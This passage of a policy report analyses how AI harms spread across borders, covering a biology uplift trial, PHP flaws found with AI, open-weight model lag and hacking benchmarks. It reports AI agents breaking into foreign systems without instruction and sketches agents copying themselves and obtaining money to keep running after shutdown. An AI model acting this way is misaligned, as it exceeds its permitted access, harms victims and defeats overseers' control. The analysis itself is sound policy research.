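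Control also belongs to particular companies and to the governments that can give them orders. The United States can contain many harms by stopping an American model at the source. Australia can block a product at home and fine the seller, but it can't stop an agent running in a data centre in another country. A large market can put pressure on a company without a treaty, as the national blocks on Grok's images showed. A small country has less leverage and may have to rely on the company's goodwill or on Washington.

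All this applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Defenders have AI too

Programs that find vulnerabilities faster than any human existed long before language models. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a piece of software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Anybody can download fuzzers, including criminals, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Organisations that work on cyberdefence also paid for much of the development. Internet worms, which spread from computer to computer and caused billions of dollars in damage, likewise led to better defences rather than government restrictions on access to computers. Companies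 improved their browsers and operating systems, tested and patched them more systematically, and paid outsiders who reported vulnerabilities.

Safeguards unrelated to AI also help. A fraudster with a perfect copy of somebody's voice still has to move the money through a bank that can freeze it. In the British test runs, one maintainer's refusal kept an agent's malicious code out of an open-source project. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues from decades of debate about nuclear power and climate change that new risks are usually more like old ones, and workable remedies closer at hand, than people admit. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI and accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

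But having access to a tool doesn't mean using it. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. They don't expect a smooth transition. The last one wasn't smooth either, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The argument from slow adoption weakens the argument from defence. If organisations take years to use AI well, they will also take years to use it well for security, while attackers can start immediately. Suppose that 10,000 hospitals run the same vulnerable software. Even if 95% of them repaired it in time, an excellent result by most standards, 500 would remain vulnerable.

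Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not analyse its attack logs. A developer that tightens its filters to limit misuse may take a tool away from people responding to an attack.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of imagined futures for policymakers, illustrates how much could depend on organisations with weaker defences. One scenario, in which AI progress levels off, has two endings. In the mild one, cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have good AI-assisted defences, and most people have time to adapt. In the other, a research collective removes the safeguards from a capable open model. Automated hacking then overwhelms shops, logistics networks and municipal governments, and the United States, the EU and China hastily pass matching laws. These scenarios are not evidence, but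 it seems right that strong defences at banks would not protect a country whose town halls and clinics are easy targets.

### The worst misuse takes more than knowledge

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a person who wants to make a biological weapon needs not only instructions but also materials, access to specialised equipment, and tacit know-how, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Governments can intervene at each of these steps without regulating AI, for instance by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

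The best public test of how much AI helps with the practical part is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

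Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers had expected AI to help a lot, as had the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
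| Researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference in results between participants with AI and those without could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI had particular trouble with DNA assembly, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work by watching somebody do it.

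The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. More of its members also succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So for those people and those models, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

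The main limitation is that the trial used the best models of mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist would be much better at recognising wrong answers and asking better questions. In other ways the participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project.

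Low success rates are also less reassuring when a harm spreads by itself, because one success may be enough. The risk then depends on how many people try as well as on each person's chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten people a year make a serious attempt and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one would succeed every 100 years. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, the interval would fall to about 71 years. If AI also encouraged a hundred people a year to try instead of ten, it would fall to about seven. The trial wasn't designed to measure how many people would try, though participants with AI did start more of the tasks.

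Practical obstacles do protect against AI harms, and they are probably the most important protection against the worst harm. But the evidence that they still work is getting old, and it comes from people who had no training and did not intend harm.

### If harms stay local, countries can experiment

If AI harms stay local, disagreement between governments about AI matters less and may even be useful. Suppose each possible rule for AI companions for children has a one in four chance of working well. If every country adopts the same rule, the chance of finding a good one is 25%. If five countries try five different rules, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Other countries can then copy it. This assumes that somebody measures the results and that what works in one country works in another, and neither is guaranteed.

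If AI harms stay local, international coordination would bring rather little benefit to offset the drawbacks that Bengio and colleagues describe, which are reduced sovereignty, less policy experimentation and slow negotiation. When Grok produced sexualised images, Indonesia banned it and Britain opened an investigation. A single agreed response would have forced at least one of them into a policy it had not chosen, and nobody could have compared the two approaches. Negotiators would also have spent months on a problem that each country could begin to deal with in days.

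An agreement can also make a wrong rule harder to undo. In the 1990s the US government put export controls on encryption software, which the courts and later administrations rolled back. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. If a hundred countries had written those controls into a treaty, removing them would have been much harder. Governments are also poor at predicting which harms to negotiate about. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections, as many people had predicted it would, and that the delusions some chatbots encourage had surprised most observers.

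These arguments don't justify leaving AI unregulated. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The local scenario depends on those laws and on national authorities to enforce them, and in many countries the authorities are weak or missing. A country can easily copy a good rule from abroad, but it needs inspectors, judges and money to enforce it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that institutions in the Global South often struggle to adapt, and describes a possible future in which some countries build bureaucracies for superhuman AI while others are still extending internet access.

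### Many local harms can add up without becoming a global problem

The choice between national and international policy depends on who can stop a harm, not on its total size. If employers in thirty countries use the biased hiring tool, the total harm is enormous, but the countries can stop all of it by acting separately.

The objection is stronger when local harms affect one another. Thirty countries might each be able to cope with a computer failure alone, but not if the same failure hit them all in the same week and they all needed help from the same few hundred specialists. Local damage can also weaken something that countries share. If AI-written papers filled the medical journals of a few countries with false results, doctors everywhere would have less reliable evidence.

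A simple test of whether a harm is local is whether a country can fix its own share of the problem and have it stay fixed. Wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches meet this test, but scams run from abroad can continue however good the local police are. Calling the damage from these scams a collection of local harms would hide what they have in common.

### What would count against the local scenario

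One bad incident would not refute the local scenario, since contained harms can be severe. The following observations would weaken it:

- A country blocks an AI product, and the harm to its residents continues at about the same rate because people abroad keep causing it.
- The same AI-assisted attack hits hospitals or town halls in many countries within days, and most of them can't install the repair in time.
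- A developer withholds a capability as too dangerous, and criminals get an equivalent elsewhere before defenders have prepared.
- A repeat of the biology trial with current models finds a large benefit, perhaps close to the doubling that the researchers originally assumed. A large benefit for people with some training would be more worrying still.
- AI agents become reliable enough for banks and hospitals to hand over whole processes within a year or two, without anybody checking the work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.
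- Years after well-equipped regulators have removed a faulty product, it is still doing the same damage in countries that could not act on the warning.

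## How could harm from AI spread from one country to others?

A faulty model, a copied file, a virus and a false alarm reach other countries by different routes, so a government that can block one may have no defence against another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards disaster needs its own explanation: the first failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any chance to recover. This is because evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. They are writing about human extinction, but the rule is just as useful for smaller disasters.

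Three of the seven channels below have already carried harm across borders, most of it fairly minor. The evidence for the other four comes more from tests, older technologies and natural disasters.

### One model serves many countries

Foreign users of a leading model are usually already connected to the developer's computers. A bad update, an outage or corrupted data therefore reaches them as fast as the developer releases it, often within hours.

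Harm from AI has spread across borders several times. Grok's sexualised images and the June suspension of Anthropic's models each affected people in many countries at once. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes a slower case, in which a Russian network called Pravda planted pro-Kremlin stories and several AI models then repeated them as legitimate information. People could absorb the propaganda without visiting a Russian website.

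Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. For example, thirty hospitals in thirty countries might each use an AI system that is down on 1% of days. If the systems are separate and fail independently, three or more hospitals lose theirs on the same day roughly once a year. If all thirty use the same system, the average number of failures per hospital is the same, but they all lose it together three or four times a year.

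Insurers seem to treat isolated AI errors differently from systemic risks. According to Tran, major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the damage are fairly easy to identify. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley are looking to exclude AI liabilities arising from systemic risks. An insurer can pay for scattered mistakes out of its premiums, but it could be ruined if the same mistake led to ten thousand claims.

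A government can block a faulty model at home, or require hospitals to keep a manual procedure or a second supplier whose product runs on a different model. It can't repair a model that belongs to a foreign company, but the developer can usually do so quickly, which makes this one of the easier channels to reverse.

### Nobody can recall a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer may publish the files or a thief may copy them, and they then cross borders as fast as people can download them. A competitor can also train its own model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Withdrawing the original model has no effect on existing copies or imitations.

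The publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know who has the files, since people can pass them on. A government can order everyone to delete them, but the order binds only people in its jurisdiction, and the people the government worries about most are the least likely to obey. Deletion also has to be complete, because any remaining copy can be copied thousands of times. If 100,000 people have the files and 99.9% of them comply, 100 copies remain. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much either, because people can keep the old one or train the safeguards out of the new one.

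Releasing a model's files is irreversible, but people can still limit the harm. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent computers from cloud companies, which governments can regulate. Websites can stop offering the files, which will put off casual users. Defenders can fix the software vulnerabilities that a model can find, which makes the model less dangerous, but knowledge about pathogens doesn't go out of date in the same way.

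A country that relies on foreign closed models is exposed to the supplier's faults and to orders from the supplier's government. Open weights remove that exposure because they cannot be withdrawn once released, but they give the same capability to everyone else, including criminals.

Developers regularly publish model weights, and people copy them. It is much harder to identify a serious cross-border harm that would not have happened without an open release, because attackers can often choose among several open and closed models. The argument that open releases could cause large-scale harm still rests mostly on an analogy with other information that nobody has managed to suppress. Reliably preventing harm from spreading this way requires action before the weights are published, which only the developer and its home government can take.

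### Countries share software

PHP is a free programming language that runs on the servers behind websites. According to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026), it is used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is identifiable, including every site built on WordPress. A flaw in PHP is therefore already present in nearly every country when somebody discovers it.

PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes two such flaws, which became public in October 2026. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request, and its clean-up routine then treats the half-finished data as valid. In the second, information from one request remains after PHP has freed the memory that held it, and a later request uses it by mistake. Either flaw could let a stranger run commands on the server without logging in. People made the mistakes behind these flaws, some of them more than a decade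 earlier, and AI helped researchers find them and work out how an attacker could use them.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language, had missed an earlier chance to fix the memory problem. A developer saw the first signs of it in 2024, during an outside audit, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The security team feared publishing a wrong fix and was busy with other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

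According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August a Calif researcher found a way to exploit an old flaw, and OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, made its own discovery with AI later that month. The repair took ten weeks and, The Indian Express reports, changed more than 10,000 lines of code. Meanwhile, OpenAI and its partners told the White House, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad about the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Everyone was supposed to keep it secret until 22 October.

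They nearly managed it. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence in UTC, based on the Foundation's account:

- 20 October, about 15:00: The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, without technical details.
- 19:30: The PHP project announced that it would publish the fixes at 14:00 the next day, 24 hours early.
- About 20:00: Calif posted a video of a working attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
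- 21 October, 07:41: Chainguard, a software security company that had received the fixes in advance, released them more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could now study repairs that most users could not yet install.
- 14:00: The scheduled time for the official fixes.

Somebody may have known about the bug even earlier, because Amazon detected an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*.

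The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took websites offline as a precaution, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own, according to The Tribune's *Government websites in Europe, elsewhere go dark*. The Wikimedia Foundation tried to keep Wikipedia and its other wikis running but shut down many supporting services, according to its *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026). Volunteers who ran some of these services had to make changes before the services could come back. One security researcher expected the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet".

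SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of 26 October, there had been no widespread exploitation and no publicly known break-in at a real organisation, although one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. A researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed, but against decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack.

Some attacks had succeeded by then. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream uncovered. The attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It compromised 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October, then concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*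 (2026) reports that attackers also used the flaws against Check Point's security gateways from 30 October, in some cases with destructive tools. Still, about three weeks after the fixes, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts.

The main reason seems to be that PHP servers differ from one another. An attacker has to know how a particular copy of PHP arranges its memory, and a wrong guess tends to crash the process. Firewalls of the same make and version are more alike, which may be why Dream's attacker wrote a separate tool for them. None of these attacks spread from machine to machine by itself, as the WannaCry worm did in 2017. But PHP servers may not stay this hard to attack, because the security firm Trail of Bits has an unpublished attack that its chief executive says works on ordinary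 servers.

Each government could install the fix on its own machines without negotiating with others, and the United States gave its federal agencies until 29 October to do so. But they all depended on the same few people to write the fix, and no government could install it on all the world's servers. On 19 November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). That figure may be too high if it relies on version numbers, which ITPro reports were unreliable. Many of the servers, though, run versions so old that the PHP project no longer repairs them.

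The damage from this vulnerability was modest. But on the same day in November, PHP fixed 18 more vulnerabilities. Seven were critical, and a security firm had found at least one of those with AI. OpenAI expects such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". If each needs ten weeks of secret work by a small team, secrecy will fail again.

### A pathogen spreads physically

If somebody made a dangerous pathogen with the help of AI, the AI would matter only at the start. After that, infected people would carry the disease across borders, as they do with natural diseases. Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak this way, so this is an argument by analogy. The evidence that AI helps people make pathogens is much weaker than the overwhelming evidence that diseases spread, and the 2025 laboratory trial did not settle whether AI helps.

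A single government can close its border, but this mostly delays an outbreak's arrival. Suppose an outbreak abroad, and with it the number of infected travellers, doubles every five days. A country that turns back 90% of those travellers gains about 17 days, because their number takes 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Turning back 99% gains about 33 days. In the earlier illustration, the response took 20 weeks and the outbreak was beyond control after ten. To gain the missing ten weeks, or 14 doublings, the country would have to stop all but one in about 16,000 infected travellers. A remote island might manage that for a while, but a country with busy land borders would not.

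A pandemic is easier to prevent before anyone is infected, but even then one country's rules leave gaps. If it requires its own companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a buyer may find a supplier abroad that doesn't. After release, doctors may catch the first cases before anyone has travelled, and later a vaccine may slow the spread, but neither helps people who have already died. A terrible pandemic would not necessarily cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why scattered populations could not survive and adapt.

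### Automated systems react to each other

Two programs can cause damage together even if each does what its owner intended. Fernández Ashman and colleagues recall the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes.

The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described what happened in a joint report that autumn. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.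 Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

The crash is a good precedent for how fast harm can spread, but a poor one for how it crosses borders. It started in American markets, and the programs were far simpler than today's AI. It was also unusually easy to stop, because all trading in those contracts went through one exchange, which could halt it. No single body can do the same for AI systems run by different companies in different countries.

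Later examples are slower. In Germany, fuel prices rose after pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, and researchers have reported something similar among large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. Competition authorities can deal with such cases one market at a time. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a water supply and used it up faster, until the system collapsed. This has appeared only in tests. They describe a hypothetical power failure in which somebody feeds false data to connected AI systems that control a grid, and one outage leads to others. Neighbouring countries often connect their grids, so such a failure could cross a border within seconds.

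If the harm window is a few minutes, a cabinet has no time to meet, so detection, decision and implementation all have to be automatic, through limits installed beforehand. For example, a grid operator can set its equipment to disconnect from a neighbouring grid in trouble. This protects its own customers but may deprive the neighbour of power when it needs it. Tran expects the same tension in other fast crises, where governments are tempted to act alone even as the crisis shows why coordination would help.

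Finding the cause afterwards may also be hard. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the EU's draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents for assuming that each incident involves one system failing on one occasion. When several systems cause a failure together, each company may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

### Agents act on foreign systems without instruction

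Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into the Australian Medicare portal or Hugging Face. An agent with an internet connection can reach a server on another continent about as easily as one in the next room, so it can cross a border in seconds, and the victim may not find out for weeks.

So far, repairing the victim's system and stopping the agent at its source have been enough, because someone responsible controlled the machines the agents ran on. Humans would start to lose control when that was no longer true. An agent might copy itself to outside computers and obtain money or stolen access to keep running there, even after its developer had shut down the original. The developer's home country would then have little more power over it than any other country.

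This worse case has been argued for but not observed, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as conditions for such a catastrophe, but they warn that these are not a universal checklist and would not be sufficient. The incidents of 2026 show a good deal of autonomy and access but much less persistence. Agents in the British tests left messages that later agents used, but none of the agents is known to have outlasted an attempt to stop it.

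Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G widens if capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may still be stronger than necessary, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is a reminder to consider both capability and control, but nobody can use it to calculate a level of danger.

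People could also lose control without an AI escaping, by handing so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Competition could spread this between countries. A government that insisted on human decisions in its army or banks might fear falling behind one that did not. It could still refuse to hand those decisions to AI, but it would bear the disadvantage alone.

### A state takes an accident for an attack

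A victim who finds an intruder logging in from a foreign server with stolen credentials can't easily tell whether a spy, a criminal or a runaway AI agent is responsible. Australia complained about the Medicare breach but, as an ally of the United States, did not suspect an act of war.

If the same agent broke into the Chinese defence ministry's network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States. If an American company explained weeks later that an internal test had gone wrong, the officials might reasonably think it was lying. If they had already retaliated, the US government would have seen what looked like an unprovoked attack. The original breach might have done almost no damage, and most of the harm would come from the retaliation.

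No AI accident is known to have caused such an exchange, so the case for this channel also relies on analogy. The best-known precedent is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Tran lists miscalculations in AI-assisted nuclear command among the possible cross-border harms. In that setting, a person in Petrov's position would have minutes to decide and might be looking at an AI system's confident recommendation.

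The PHP attacks showed how uncertain the first reports of an intrusion can be. On 23 October, the research group Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link. Dream attributed the firewall campaign to a Chinese attacker partly because of the Chinese AI models involved, Greig reports. Another expert thought the campaign matched a known Chinese group, so Dream may well be right. But the use of Chinese models is weak evidence that an attacker is Chinese, because people all over the world use them, and this attacker had also installed Claude Code, an American tool.

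Either government can stop this chain of events by itself. The victim can wait for better evidence, or the country the agent came from can admit the accident early. But neither can make the other believe what it says, and a government that has automated its retaliation may be unable to wait.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Evidence | Speed | Reversibility | Can one country contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
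| One model serves many countries | Observed | Minutes to hours | Usually good; images already shared can't be recalled | Partly; it can block the model, but the developer has to repair it |
| Copied weights | Copying observed; large-scale harm argued from analogy | Hours | None for the release; some of the harm is preventable | Only before publication, in the developer's home country |
| Shared software | Observed | Hours to days once the flaw is known | Good for servers, poor for stolen data | On its own systems, once a fix exists |
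| Pathogen made with AI help | Argued from analogy | Weeks | Deaths are irreversible | Before release or at the first cases; hardly ever later |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | Observed within countries; shared-resource collapse only in tests; cross-border cascades argued from analogy | Seconds to minutes; longer for consumer prices | Often good | Its own part, if automatic cut-offs are already in place |
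| Agents acting without instruction | Breaches observed; loss of control argued from tests and analogy | Seconds to days | Good for the known breaches; possibly none after loss of control | The host country can, while somebody there controls the machines |
| Accident taken for an attack | Argued from analogy | Minutes to days | Good until somebody retaliates | Either side can hold back, but neither controls the other |

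## How much time passes between a first warning and widespread harm?

A warning about AI can come before the harm. A company may find in testing that its new model can break into computer networks, months before criminals have a model that can do the same. Defenders then have those months as well as the harm window, W, which starts only when the harm does:

time available = adaptation buffer + W

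The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. For hacking, this buffer provides nearly all the time available to respond, because widespread harm may follow only a few days after attacks begin. With a biased hiring tool, by contrast, there is no dangerous capability to watch for, but the harm takes months to build up.

### How the buffer works

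Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the idea in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but argues against trying to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely because she doesn't think it would work.

Toner starts from the observation that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. The delay may be even shorter. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

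A dangerous capability starts with one or two companies, spreads to their competitors and eventually reaches people who want to misuse it. Each year, a ban would have to cover more machines, including cheaper ones. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

In the meantime, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can repair software or stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as trying to control its spread.

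One of the two ways Toner suggests to lengthen the buffer is to delay open releases. The Chinese developer Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model that is good at hacking. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also held back the weights while it finished its safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

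The other way is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, because people can use a buffer only if they know it has started. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices, so she may have been too early, but that is safer than recognizing the buffer too late.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

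The lag of open-weight models behind the leading models is the best available measure of the time between a first warning and widespread harm. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI).

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's main score to be higher than the leading model's would raise the average lag to six months.

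Open models also lag further behind on tests their developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer lag probably better reflects general ability.

For misuse, though, hacking ability matters more than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, reports that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released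 between January and September 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, but the tests differed, so this doesn't mean the lag has grown again.

The lag also depends on how reliable the open model has to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 on average. An attacker who can try ten times may need only one success, so the lag can end well before an open model matches the best closed ones. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real one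 the nine failed attempts might have set off alarms.

### Why the lag is so short

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Later developers benefit from better methods and don't have to repeat the first developer's failed experiments.

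They can also use distillation. The imitator sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The imitator gets finished examples, so it doesn't have to repeat the first developer's trial and error to find out which ways of solving a problem work. It can start on the day the stronger model goes on sale, because ordinary customer access is enough.

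A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the first model with some capability costs $500 million to train, an imitator can afford $50 million, and the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of f each year. The imitator catches up after

t = log(500/50) / log f

years. If f is 3, that is about 25 months, and if f is 10, it is 12 months. If distillation halves what the imitator has to spend, the times fall to about 18 and 8 months. All these inputs are made up. How much distillation contributes to the real lag is hard to say, because companies that do it have little reason to publish the details.

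Developers can slow distillation by blocking customers who ask suspiciously many questions, or by not selling the model. An imitator also needs a decent model to start from, and its copy may be weak on subjects that its questions didn't cover.

A capability may also become far cheaper to use once it reaches open models. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

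### How fast new capabilities arrive

A six-month lag helps less if the leading models improve a lot in six months. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon published by METR, the group that also collects agent incidents. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length, in expert time, at which an agent would succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

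*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

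METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and that the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

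There are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of office work:

- The tasks are self-contained and have clear right answers, and METR itself says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do worse on messier ones.
- Equal multiples are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
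- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

These objections are weaker for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 during a six-month lag. If the trend held, a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its computer systems would finish when the leading models could handle tasks about 14 times as long as when it started, so it would have planned its defenses for much less capable attackers.

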